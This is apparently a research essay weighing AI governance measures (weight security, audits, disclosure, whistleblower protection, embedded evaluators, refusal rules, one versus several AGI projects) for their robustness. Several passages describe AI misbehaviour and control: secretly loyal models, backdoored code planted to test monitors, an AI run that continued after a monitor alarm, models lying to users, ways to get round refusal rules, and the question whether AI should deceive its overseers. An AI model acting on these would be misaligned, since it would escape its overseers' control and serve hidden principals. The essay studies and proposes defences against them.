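METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, had two security incidents in 2026. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of METR's credit. In May, attackers searched METR's systems for weaknesses and tried to reach internal data through a part that METR had accidentally exposed. METR (2026) believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either case, but considers both near-misses. To limit the damage from any leak, METR gives unreleased models codenames such as "playful-panda" and lets only the staff working on an evaluation see the model's answers (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026).

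The risk of theft depends on where the auditors work. Suppose a project cuts its chance of theft from 10% to 2%, then sends a copy of the weights to an auditor with a 5% chance of theft. The total risk rises to about 7% (1 − 0.98 × 0.95), which undoes most of the improvement. If the auditors examine the model at the project's site instead, there is no second copy to steal.

On-site auditors don't all need to see everything. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes that general auditors read policies and financial records through the company's ordinary systems. Technical evaluators would examine the weights in a "clean room", a computing environment with no outside connection and no way to export data. Charnock and colleagues add that companies can log what auditors do and give them accounts that expire automatically. Auditors who don't need to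 be on site can study a model's internal activity through a controlled connection while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

The clean room has to protect the auditors' secrets too, so *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends environments in which the company can neither see nor influence the tests. One way to do this is confidential computing, which runs the tests in a sealed part of a computer called a secure enclave. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic supplied a model and the UK government's AI institute supplied questions about biology. The enclave held both, and produced certificates showing that it had run only code both sides had approved. The evaluation took less than two hours, but trials of this kind have so far used only small systems, and leading models will need much larger enclaves.

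METR's work at Anthropic is an example of extensive on-site access that still leaves problems unsolved. METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it lets evaluators see the information and report their conclusions. METR also examined a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

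In a related assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative because that evidence could help other developers move faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses the removal and describes the kinds of evidence that are missing, but readers still have to trust METR's judgment of material they can't see.

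That is a serious weakness. The researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks people can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on judgments they can't examine. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI might try to escape human control. AI evaluators therefore often have to invent their tests, whereas financial auditors can apply established rules. Having several teams examine the same evidence separately would help. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends this for its highest level of audit, with teams that don't depend on the same people or tools, but considers audits at that level infeasible for now.

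Anthropic withheld the evidence to protect its know-how. Keeping know-how secret conflicts with public scrutiny far more than keeping weights secret does. A company can publish the methods and results of a safety test without releasing the model, but it often can't explain why its research is speeding up without giving rivals useful information. This is another reason to protect weights more strictly than ideas.

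If several projects share an auditor, they also share a weakness, because a thief who breaks into the auditor's systems might learn something about every company. Separate audit teams for each company would reduce that risk. A single project has no domestic rivals, but it could cite national security to refuse an audit. Its auditors would therefore need security clearances as well as powers set by law.

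### When better security does more good than harm

Security research can also affect how many projects there are. Cheap protection that any company can use removes one of the main arguments for merging projects, while very expensive compulsory protection would strengthen the case for merging. *Implications of the AI security gap* says the government may join forces with one company and stop the others, and advises companies to build tight security early so that the government chooses them. If one company alone had the best security, it could become the obvious basis for a single project. Researchers can make this less likely by sharing what they develop with every leading project.

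With several projects, security research is very likely to do more good than harm, provided the least secure leading company adopts the results and the new measures don't greatly slow safety work. The case is less certain for a single project. Its weights may already be safer, so burdensome security would bring less benefit, although heavier attacks would increase that benefit. It also matters more that outsiders can inspect the project and that its leader can't bypass every security control alone. If neither is true, better security could protect an aspiring dictator from the people most able to stop him. Funders can lower that risk by favouring research on ways to detect tampering, require several people to approve changes to the weights, and let auditors examine a model without taking a copy.

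## Other measures put to the same test

Both of Hadshar and Davidson's measures work better when outsiders can see what a project is doing. Several other proposals try to make that possible, or to limit what the people in charge can do with AI, so they are obvious candidates for the same test.

### Disclosing what unreleased models can do

AI companies use their best models internally before they announce them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, guesses in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that a new ability typically exists for three to nine months before the public hears about it. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to keep AGI secret for longer while they use it to automate their research, because they will fear a public backlash, faster competitors and a shutdown.

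A few dozen people would then have to judge whether the systems were safe, and a handful of executives and White House officials would decide which warnings to act on. If they judged badly, misaligned AI could become very powerful before anyone else knew it existed. They would have the means to take over the government even if they judged well. Kokotajlo used to think that openness would make the race worse, but now believes rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway. He also thinks secrecy tends to keep information from people who should have it, since the Manhattan Project hid the atomic bomb from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

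He doesn't want companies to publish their weights. Under his proposal, once a model reached a set score on certain tests, its developer would publish its best internal results. The developer would also let at least 10,000 outside researchers use its internal models under heavy monitoring, and maintain a public "safety case", a document arguing that the company is not endangering people.

Existing law requires much less. California and New York already make developers publish safety frameworks and reports on the abilities and risks of their models, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. But Pistillo and colleagues point out that the model reports appear only at public release and don't cover how a company uses AI in its own research. California's law, SB 53, also requires the largest developers to send a state office summaries of the risks from models they use internally,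 but these aren't public. Companies volunteer figures on their use of AI in research, but each uses its own measure. OpenAI reports 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every human workday in its research organisation, while Anthropic reports the share of its research that AI leads, so nobody can tell which company has automated more. Pistillo and colleagues want a federal standard that would make such figures comparable.

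With several projects, a common standard would let officials compare companies, and no company would be the only one revealing its progress to rivals. Disclosure matters more with a single project, because no competitors are forcing it to release its models. It is also harder to enforce. A state generally can't regulate the federal government, so a federal project could ignore SB 53 unless Congress imposed similar duties on it.

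Even for private companies, state laws may not last. In June 2026 one leading developer proposed that Congress copy the laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then override state laws, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) recounts. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Separate state laws also help if the federal government abuses its power, because the federal government can't quietly stop enforcing them.

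Disclosure could affect how many projects there are. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post argued that a president who learned about AGI would take control of it, by nationalising the developer or by subtler pressure, and doubted that going public would help much. A takeover seems most likely if only the president finds out. If Congress, the courts and the public learn about AGI at the same time, a quiet takeover would be harder, though public alarm could also increase support for nationalisation. Disclosing abilities and safety evidence, but not training methods, probably passes the test, though the risk of a government takeover is the main doubt.

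### Protecting whistleblowers

If a project breaks its disclosure rules, its own staff are the people most likely to notice. Suppose n employees know about a serious abuse and each has an independent chance r of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

If 30 employees know about misconduct and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 45%. If legal protection raises each person's chance to 5%, the total rises to 79%. But if AI does most of the work and only ten people know, the chance is 18% without protection and 40% with it. With these numbers, protection doesn't fully make up for having fewer witnesses.

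SB 53 forbids developers from punishing safety staff who have reasonable cause to report a catastrophic danger, and requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting. The law covers people whose job is to deal with such risks, so an engineer on another team may have to rely on general employment law.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, recommends protections for a project that the US government runs itself. Technical staff would have a dissent channel in which concerns had to be resolved, not just recorded, and a surrogate could speak for anyone who wanted to stay anonymous. She suggests extending the law that protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. Urgent warnings could travel through a system like CRITIC,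 which US agencies have used since 1959 for intelligence about imminent threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under an hour.

Giving whistleblowers a fast line to the White House doesn't help if the president already supports the project's leader. Kokotajlo expects even a leader with bad intentions to tell the president about the technology early and ask for help keeping it from China. If someone later spoke out, the president would first think "Traitor!", and his officials could help discredit the whistleblower. Under a single project, staff therefore need a legal right to take classified concerns to legislators from both parties or to a court. They also risk more by speaking out, because no rival project could hire them. Whistleblower protection should do more good than harm whether there is one project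 or many, and it probably has little effect on which of the two happens.

### Evaluators who work inside the projects

Embedded evaluators work for an outside organisation but have much the same access as a company's employees, so they can find things that the company leaves out of its own reports. Amodei acknowledged in September 2026 that, in Anthropic's reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access at the same time (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*).

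Later that month, six AI companies and President Trump signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord is voluntary and creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). In his November essay, Amodei proposes making embedded evaluators one of five elements of a federal law.

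Evaluators need legal backing because a company that invites them in can also limit what they examine. METR had planned to verify how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety, but Pistillo and colleagues report that this check was dropped midway through the assessment.

With secure access, evaluators could run tests that companies have neglected. American airport security projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray feeds to see how many they spot. Pistillo and colleagues suggest testing AI companies similarly, for example by planting a code change with a backdoor to see whether AI monitors or human reviewers catch it. Companies have tested their monitors this way, but none has published a comparable test of its human reviewers. Evaluators could also measure how quickly staff react. In one OpenAI incident, a monitor raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a person began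 reviewing it three minutes later, but the AI's run continued for another two and a half hours.

If there are several projects, embedded evaluators can run the same evaluations at each and compare the results. Companies may hire whichever evaluator is most lenient, so a regulator should assign them. A single project allows no such comparison, and its evaluators have a reason to avoid offending it, because they would have nowhere else to do this work if it expelled them. It would be safer for a legislature or court to appoint and pay them. Embedded evaluators pass the test only with that protection, because a single project could otherwise use friendly evaluators to reassure people who ought to be worried.

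### Training AI to refuse illegal seizures of power

Seizing power illegally has always required many people to cooperate, and some of them could refuse. AI that can do the work of soldiers and officials removes this obstacle. Refusal rules are meant to restore it by having models trained not to help with such seizures.

To train a model to follow such a rule, a developer could write sample requests as if from presidents, generals and its own executives, such as one to plan the arrest of opposition judges. It would reward the model for refusing these and for helping with similar but lawful requests, such as planning security for a courthouse. *Claude's Constitution* already forbids Claude from helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, and tells it to refuse such requests even from Anthropic. However, the document covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and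 the company also trains models for specialised uses.

A plotter could get around a refusal rule by splitting a coup into harmless-looking tasks or by getting a legal opinion that the coup was lawful. Someone with access to the weights could train the refusals away. The rule therefore needs the same protection against tampering as the rest of the model.

Developers also have to decide how far a model should go in opposing the people in charge. Kokotajlo asks whether AI systems should defy their official instructions, deceive their overseers and alert the public if those people appear corrupt, and whom a model should side with if the government and the company's leaders disagree. Refusing an order seems much safer than actively resisting, because a model that wrongly refuses a lawful order delays some work, while one that wrongly deceives its overseers has escaped their control.

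When several companies have capable models, a plotter can use whichever refuses least, so a rule that AI must refuse to help plotters works best if every company has to adopt it. If one company secretly drops the rule, other companies' models can still help the plotter's opponents. A single project could apply a good rule to all the most advanced AI at once, but one person with enough control could also remove it from all of that AI. Refusal rules should still help whether there is one project or many, because removing them takes effort and might alert somebody. They could also affect how many projects there are, since a government has a reason to want its own AI if a private company's AI refuses its orders.

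### Designs for a single project

Some proposals, such as Hadshar and Davidson's idea of a monopoly limited to pre-training and safety testing, make sense only if the projects merge. More than five private companies would build products on the merged project's models and compete to sell them, so the project could not charge the public monopoly prices. Western companies would not race at pre-training because only the project could do it.

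The restriction would prevent many abuses, but the project would still have the most dangerous assets. It would be allowed to make AI agents that do AI research, and those agents could build secretly loyal successors. The design does nothing if several projects remain, and imposing it on them would create the monopoly it is meant to restrain.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a fuller plan, with seven safety features for a government-run project. Besides the channels for warnings and dissent, the project would have rules for pausing that both technical staff and leaders could invoke. Congress would create a board of technical experts with binding authority over decisions such as whether to train a new model. Internal auditors and a separate risk team would check the managers' work. A geopolitics division would prepare for crises such as stolen weights or an internal power grab, and researchers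 would develop ways to verify international agreements. The board would also set limits on what AI systems could do in automated research.

Technical teams would report on their models at regular intervals, whenever a model showed an ability on a set list, and each time effective compute grew by a certain factor. When Hastings-Woodhouse wrote, OpenAI's safety framework called for tests each time effective compute doubled, Anthropic's each time it grew fourfold, and Google DeepMind's each time it grew sixfold. If effective compute grew 64-fold, that would trigger six rounds of tests at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind.

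The plan as a whole is a charter for a government project, but several of its parts would be useful without one. Private companies could adopt the dissent channel and the reporting rules now, and methods of verifying an agreement with China would be useful however many Western projects there were. Funders who want measures that help with either one project or many could pay for those parts first.

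The rest may still be worth preparing. A crisis could lead the government to merge the companies within weeks, and officials would probably use whatever plan was ready. Writing a plan takes only a few researchers, so it could be worthwhile even if a merger is unlikely. But a detailed plan could make a merger look safer, and therefore make it more likely. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should merge the projects, but politicians who want a merger could still cite her work.

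### Holding several projects to one pace

Other measures are designed for several projects. One would require each project to get a central body's approval before training a model much stronger than any existing one. The body would examine the project's safety evidence and could refuse. No project would lose ground to a domestic rival by being careful, since they would all need permission.

In June 2026, Amodei argued that models that fail high safety standards should not reach the public, and that the government should reverse the release of any that already have (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Requiring approval before training would take effect earlier, before a company could use the model internally. Two federal bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, would give cabinet secretaries powers to intervene in AI, according to Pistillo and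 colleagues, but only once an emergency has begun.

Amodei's November proposals include a different limit, a waiting period before a company can use a new model to improve the next one. He recommends 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). If each model helps build the next, a 14-day wait allows at most about 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait six and a 90-day wait four. A 14-day wait would hardly slow a company that takes months to produce each model, but it would prevent a new generation every few days.

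Anthropic's shorter wait shows why such limits should apply to everyone. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called the six-week delay to the company's next model "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waits alone loses time that its rivals don't. A waiting period could also slow a single project, but that project could adopt one without worrying about domestic rivals.

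Central approval does little under one project if the same government runs both the project and the body that approves its work. It could help if the body were independent, like the board Hastings-Woodhouse proposes. A law that required any developer, public or private, to get independent permission might be robustly good, even though a law written only to coordinate rival companies would not be. Either law could still affect whether there is one project or many. A regulator that approved only the richest company's plans would create a monopoly, whereas one that kept several companies' work safe would weaken the case for merging them.

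### Measures that choose the structure

The test can't settle whether to merge the projects, because a merger mainly changes how many there are. Someone with strong evidence that one project is better than many, or the reverse, could reasonably support or oppose a merger, but could not call that choice robustly good.

Antitrust action has the opposite effect, since regulators can block a merger or break up a company that dominates the market. It has some advantage under uncertainty because companies that stay separate can still merge later, whereas separating two companies that have combined their staff, code and weights doesn't restore the old balance. This argument is weaker if a merger must happen early to help. Antitrust law can also hinder safety, because an agreement between competitors to slow down may look like an illegal agreement to restrict supply.

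Hadshar and Davidson's version of forced weight sharing would let rivals buy any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of the leader's best model. If the leader's effective compute grows tenfold a year, rivals get models about a year behind. If AI research speeds that growth up to a hundredfold a year, the delay shrinks to six months, but the leader's best model still has ten times the effective compute of the best model rivals can buy.

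Each buyer is also another place from which someone could steal the weights. Selling access to the model instead would avoid extra copies, but rivals would depend on the leader to keep the service running. If there is only one project, there are no rivals to receive the weights, unless the government creates some by sharing them. Someone who thinks a monopoly is both likely and dangerous could still find forced sharing worthwhile, provided the buyers have good security.

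The table classifies the measures. The verdicts are judgments, because nobody has measured these effects.

| Measure | Effect under one project | Effect under several | Effect on which structure arises | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of unreleased models' abilities | Large benefit, but the government may classify the information | Lets officials compare companies; may help rivals a little | Could prompt a government takeover | Probably robustly good |
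| Whistleblower protection | Large benefit if reports can reach people outside the executive branch | Helps enforce other rules | Little | Robustly good |
| Embedded evaluators | Helps if the project can't choose or expel them | Helps, especially with common tests | Little | Robustly good with legal backing |
| Refusal rules | Cover all leading AI, but one leader may be able to remove them | Help most if every company has them | May give a government a reason to build its own AI | Probably robustly good |
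| Restricting a single project to pre-training and safety testing | Reduces its power if somebody enforces the limits | None | May make a merger more acceptable | Structure-specific |
| Safety features for a government-run project | Could greatly improve it | None as a package, though some parts transfer | May make a merger more acceptable | Structure-specific, with some robust parts |
| Central approval to coordinate rivals' training | Little, unless the body is independent of the project | Reduces racing | Could favour the largest company or weaken the case for merging | Structure-specific; a broader version might be robust |
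| Merger | Nothing left to merge | Ends competition between Western projects and concentrates power | Creates a single project | Depends on which structure is better |
| Antitrust action | Little against a government project; could break up a private one | Preserves competition, but may hinder safety agreements | Favours several projects | Depends on which structure is better |
| Forced sharing of weights | None, unless used to create rivals | Limits the leader's advantage, but makes theft easier | Favours several projects | Depends on which structure is better |

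## The case for putting these measures first

A measure can do good under both structures and still be a poor use of the next million dollars. Hadshar and Davidson nevertheless advise people to work on getting a good version of either structure, rather than on bringing about a single project. The argument for that advice has four premises:

1. It is unclear whether one project or several would be better.
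2. Good and bad versions of the same structure differ more than the two structures do.
3. Some measures make a good version more likely under both structures.
4. Extra effort achieves more when it goes into those measures than when it goes into the fight over structure.

Hadshar and Davidson state the first two premises. To support the second, they contrast a monopoly that gives a small group unchecked power with an accountable one, and regulation that wastes safety staff's time with regulation that reliably prevents disasters. They find it hard to rank the structures but easy to say which version of each they would prefer. They assert the third premise by giving two examples. They never state the fourth, but the argument needs it, because a large gap between good and bad versions is no reason to work on the problem if nobody can affect which version we get.

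Hadshar and Davidson are equally keen on robust measures and on designing rules for one particular structure, so putting robust measures first also goes further than they do.

### What a percentage point is worth

As an invented example, suppose the world would be worth 80 if a single project goes well and 20 if it goes badly, and 85 or 25 if there are several projects. If each structure has a 50% chance of going well, the expected value is 50 with a single project and 55 with several.

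Raising the chance of a good version by one percentage point, whichever structure arises, adds 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 to the expected value. Moving one percentage point of probability from a single project to several adds 0.01 × 5 = 0.05. A campaign to change the structure would therefore have to move 12 points of probability to match a one-point rise in the chance of a good version.

But most people who care about structure think it affects quality. Someone who fears a coup might expect a single project to go well only 20% of the time and several projects 70%. The expected values are then 32 and 67, so each point of shift is worth 0.35. If d is the chance that several projects go well minus the chance that a single one does, a one-point shift towards several is worth

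(5 + 60 × d) ÷ 100.

A negative result means that the shift should go the other way, as in the last row of this table.

| What someone expects | One project goes well | Several go well | Value of a one-point shift | Shift that matches one point of quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure doesn't affect quality | 50% | 50% | 0.05, towards several | 12 points |
| A single project would probably abuse its power | 20% | 70% | 0.35, towards several | 1.7 points |
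| Competing projects would probably neglect safety | 60% | 30% | 0.13, towards one | 4.6 points |

In every row, raising the chance of a good version by one point is worth more than shifting the odds between one project and many by one point, but the costs of the two may differ greatly. Suppose $10 million spent on audits and security raises the chance of a good version by half a point, which is worth 0.3. The same money spent on lobbying would have to shift the odds by more than 6 points in the first row, about 0.9 in the second or 2.3 in the third to do better. Someone who is confident of the figures in the second row, and knows of a campaign that could shift the odds by a full point for the same money, should choose the campaign.

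By the same arithmetic, a measure that works only under a single project is worth 0.6 per point if that project comes about and nothing otherwise. At even odds, its expected value is 0.3 per point, so it has to improve quality twice as much as a robust measure to be equally valuable.

The best support for the fourth premise comes from a commenter on Hadshar and Davidson's post who disputed several of their other claims. The commenter argued that the president and a few close advisers would probably decide whether to centralise, but would leave the details to lower-level officials, who are easier to reach and have more time to listen. That is plausible for the design of a government project. Many technical measures have a different advantage, since a company can adopt them without asking any politician.

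### Would a merger slow AI down?

Some critics reject the first premise because they think one effect of centralisation outweighs all the others. A commenter (John Wentworth, according to a later comment) wrote that centralisation "would likely massively slow down capabilities progress". Hadshar and Davidson had listed bureaucracy as something that might shrink the American lead over China, but people who think safety research needs more time see a slowdown as a major benefit.

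The commenters argued about historical examples. The Manhattan Project's speed shows little about merging existing projects, because hardly anyone in the West had been working on an atomic bomb before it. Wentworth pointed to nuclear fusion, where he said many groups were learning quickly in the 1960s until one faction won most of the government money for ever larger tokamaks (doughnut-shaped reactors) and progress became very slow. Others replied that fusion had first needed better magnets and electronics, and that the field may have centralised because the problem was hard. Another commenter estimated that about half of today's fusion companies use non-tokamak designs from the 1960s, which suggests that centralisation delayed some promising work.

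AI companies also depend on thousands of small decisions about hiring, data and failed training runs. One commenter thought a badly run organisation could make less progress than a well-run one with a tenth of the budget. Another guessed a merger would speed up AI because it would pool so many resources. Nobody in the discussion had evidence from AI itself.

Even if a merger slowed AI down, the delay might not make anyone safer. Hadshar and Davidson replied, in part, that they did not favour bureaucracy that slows everything and makes people less competent, because the most dangerous period calls for competent work on the right problems. A slowdown at a badly managed project might hold back safety research as much as everything else, while China caught up.

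Suppose, though, that the extra time raised a single project's chance of going well from 50% to 70%, with several projects still at 50%. A single project would then be better by 7, and a one-point shift towards it would be worth 0.07. The campaign for a merger would still need to shift the odds by almost 9 points to match one point of quality. Laws that impose a waiting period on every company, like those Amodei proposes, would also slow development without a merger.

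### More projects, more chances to build a misaligned AI

Another commenter compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are safe and others catastrophic, so more projects mean more draws. If each project has an independent 5% chance of building a misaligned AI, the chance that at least one does is 5% with one project and 23% with five (1 − 0.95⁵).

The commenter believes a single misaligned AI could be enough to cause a catastrophe, because destroying is easier than protecting. People are easy to kill and can be coerced through threats to their families, and new technologies such as engineered viruses seem to favour attackers. An aligned AI that arrived three months before a misaligned one might therefore offer little protection.

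Hadshar replied that more projects also mean more attempts at alignment. She worried more about a misaligned AI with no rivals than about one surrounded by powerful aligned systems. Davidson added that one responsible company could improve everyone's prospects by sharing a solution or producing experiments that prove the danger. The commenter doubted that companies would give competitors such valuable methods.

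Their disagreement greatly affects the estimated chance of avoiding catastrophe. Suppose each project has an independent 40% chance of building aligned AI. If one misaligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe, the chance of avoiding one is 40% with a single project but only 1% with five (0.4⁵). If one aligned system is enough to protect everyone, the chance with five projects is 92% (1 − 0.6⁵). Real projects use similar methods and would often fail together, which brings both five-project figures closer to 40%.

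Davidson thought that one good project would probably save the others for the next few years, but that this could reverse once AI could design world-ending weapons. In a later exchange, the commenter pointed out that people kept using OpenAI's o3 and other models that lied to them. Davidson agreed that this was some evidence against relying on customers to reward safety, though he didn't expect a typical government project to be much better. Other conversations had made him more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but probably also better than six.

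That last remark shows a weakness in the first premise. "Several" covers both two and six, and someone can be unsure whether one project is better than two but fairly confident that six is too many. Reducing six projects to two might be worth more than the comparison between one and several suggests.

The dispute was partly about what "centralisation" means. The commenter counted strict rules on who may train which models as centralisation, whereas Davidson used the term only when a single project does all the pre-training. Under Davidson's definition, a regulator could limit the number of draws while several projects remained, so limiting draws would be a way to improve quality.

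People who expect AI to escape human control may also have a reason to accept the second premise. One commenter argued that if this was likely, or if AI would pass quickly from human to superhuman ability, the number of projects would hardly matter compared with the quality of the first to arrive. But people with this view might put alignment research ahead of both of Hadshar and Davidson's measures. Alignment research can also help under either structure, so the four premises support a whole class of measures without showing that these two are the best.

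### Should someone settle the question first?

If nobody knows whether one project or many would be better, it may seem more sensible to find out than to put these measures first. Forethought, summarising Hadshar and Davidson's work, notes that there had been little analysis of whether centralising would be a good idea. A cheap study that settled the question could be extremely valuable.

An official might think it equally likely that several projects are better by 35, as in the second row of the table, or that a single project is better by 35. Pushing in either direction then has an expected value of zero. Suppose a study will identify the better structure with 60% reliability, and the official can then raise the chance of that structure by 10 percentage points. This is worth 3.5 if the study is right and −3.5 if it is wrong, so the expected gain is 0.6 × 3.5 − 0.4 × 3.5 = 0.7, slightly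 more than one point of quality is worth.

The gain depends on the official's influence, and someone who could shift the odds by only one point would gain 0.07. Research on structure is therefore most useful if it reaches the few people who will make the decision. Some of the uncertainty may also be impossible to remove in advance, since nobody can observe how China would respond to a merger until one happens.

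Still, a few researchers could study whether AGI should be built by one project or by many without taking engineers away from security. The fourth premise is therefore only a reason not to delay everything else until that question is answered.

### The same government behind both

If AGI would go well under one of the two structures, it would probably go well under the other too, since both need a competent US government. This makes the choice of structure less important, but it also casts doubt on the third and fourth premises, because a measure that needs the government's help may fail under both structures if the government is incompetent.

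Suppose the government has a 50% chance of being competent. Either structure then goes well 90% of the time with a competent government and 10% of the time with an incompetent one. Now compare two measures, each of which prevents one fifth of the failures whenever it works:

- One needs regulators to enforce it, so it works only if the government is competent. In that case, it raises the chance of success from 90% to 92%. On average, it adds one point.
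- The other is something companies can do themselves. It also adds two points with a competent government, and with an incompetent one it raises the chance of success from 10% to 28%. On average, it adds ten points.

The second measure does ten times as much good because it applies to the cases where most failures occur. This difference favours checks that a company's own staff can run, such as comparing the hash of a deployed model with the approved one. The real advantage is probably smaller, because an incompetent government could obstruct a company's own efforts, and a company's leaders can cancel a voluntary check. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the government is abusive, not just incompetent.

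A more competent government would improve both structures. In this example, each extra point of probability that the government is competent adds 0.8 points of quality, worth 0.48. Hiring technical experts into the agencies that would oversee AI may therefore be a robustly good measure, although it could also make a government takeover easier.

### A choice that may soon be final

Quality can often be improved later, whereas a merger may be permanent. On this view, people should fight now over whether there should be one project or many, and postpone the rest.

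Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives one reason for hurrying. It proposes training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, so that the project is decisively ahead and can slow down. On current trends, the largest run will cost about $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and politicians may refuse to spend that much on one project, let alone $10 trillion. An international project that starts late may therefore never get far enough ahead.

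Yet the author is more confident that somebody should work out the best version of an international project than that such a project should exist. Political opinion could change suddenly, and leaders would then act quickly. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes a similar prediction about AI politics in general from the statistician Nate Silver. He expects opinion to shift very rapidly after one major AI disruption to a system such as banking or aviation, though with only medium confidence.

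Good design can also make the choice between one project and many less final. Forethought's draft treaty is temporary, and its members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. But a project that already controlled superintelligence might ignore the deadline.

Trying to influence structure makes the most sense for someone with unusual influence at the right moment. A senator with the deciding vote on a merger might shift the odds by 50 points, which is worth 2.5 in the first row of the table and 17.5 in the second. Hardly any work on quality could match that. But the senator has to know which way to vote. For someone who is truly torn, the difficulty of dividing a merged project is mainly a reason to delay. Delay is also risky, because one company could pull so far ahead that it became the only project even without a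 merger.

### Who is already working on what

The fourth premise is about extra effort, so it depends on how much others are already doing. Ten new researchers add 50% to a field of 20 and 0.5% to a field of 2,000, and the first researchers in a field usually find the easiest results.

Lamerton (2026), in *Why Formation Research Is Working on Secret Loyalties*, says he chose secret loyalties for his new organisation because the subject was important, tractable and neglected, with "very few people" working on it. He planned a six-week pilot project, and a few months later, with help from Roger, Davidson and others, he had the first models deliberately built with a secret loyalty. Since so small an effort produced a first result, the field probably has more results that would take little work. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* also calls the problem neglected.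 Those judgments come from people who work on secret loyalties and want others to join them, but no other count of the people in the field contradicts them.

A problem can also be neglected because it isn't very serious. Banerjee points out that training a model to favour one person may have unintended results. For example, an attacker might want Claude to lean subtly towards North Korea's views whenever a conversation touches on sanctions or nuclear policy. Claude might instead learn to support authoritarian governments in general, or to behave badly in many situations, and so give the attack away. If loyalties are that hard to plant, work on preventing them is worth less. But relying on this would be risky, because an attacker with enough computing power can keep trying until a version behaves as intended.

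Information security is a large industry, and AI companies have good commercial reasons to guard their products against criminals. They have much less reason to pay for protection against the most capable states, which would cost far more and slow their staff down. The leading companies were at or below SL3 in December 2026, so ordinary incentives have not been enough. Extra money would probably do the most good if spent on SL4 and SL5 security, on tools for verifying that nobody has altered a model, and on the least secure companies.

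The fight over whether one project or many should build AGI has attracted far more powerful participants, including senators, the president and several think tanks, so one more advocate will rarely change the outcome. But careful analysis of the options is probably still scarce, and Hastings-Woodhouse's plan for a safer government project is one of the few detailed examples.

### Measures that take years

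AI progress sped up in 2026, which leaves less time for any measure. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) summarises METR's findings that progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as it used to be (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration comes from AI. At double speed, a security project that takes two years has to cope with four years' worth of progress at the old rate, or between 2.6 and 6 years' worth over the plausible range.

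Lifland and colleagues all expect that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They roughly mean an AI so good that a company would rather dismiss its human researchers than give it up. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher whom Hashim and colleagues quote, gives about a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year.

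These forecasts could change again. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' model put the chance of a speed-up this large by November below 4%. Their methods now give dates for the superhuman researcher ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. METR also cautions that much of the unpublished evidence has several plausible interpretations.

Lifland and colleagues' figures allow a rough comparison of fast and slow measures. Suppose a measure will be ready only at the end of 2027 and is useless if AI that outperforms top experts arrives first. It has a 35% to 65% chance of being ready in time, so it would have to do between 1.5 and 2.9 times as much good to be as valuable as a measure that is ready now. A measure that is ready in 2028 or 2029, the SL5 Task Force's target, would have to do even more. This comparison shows why speed matters, but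 it undervalues slow measures because better security would still protect later models.

Several parts of both measures could be in place within months. Companies can check that the deployed model is the approved one, require two people to approve changes, and test models for loyalty to likely principals. They can also limit how much data can leave a server fairly quickly. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends adding the loyalty tests to companies' internal audits. It also notes that leading models already serve millions of military personnel on classified networks, so a swapped model could do harm well before AGI. Lamerton expects his organisation's current research, which includes testing ways to detect loyalties, to take another 6 to 12 months.

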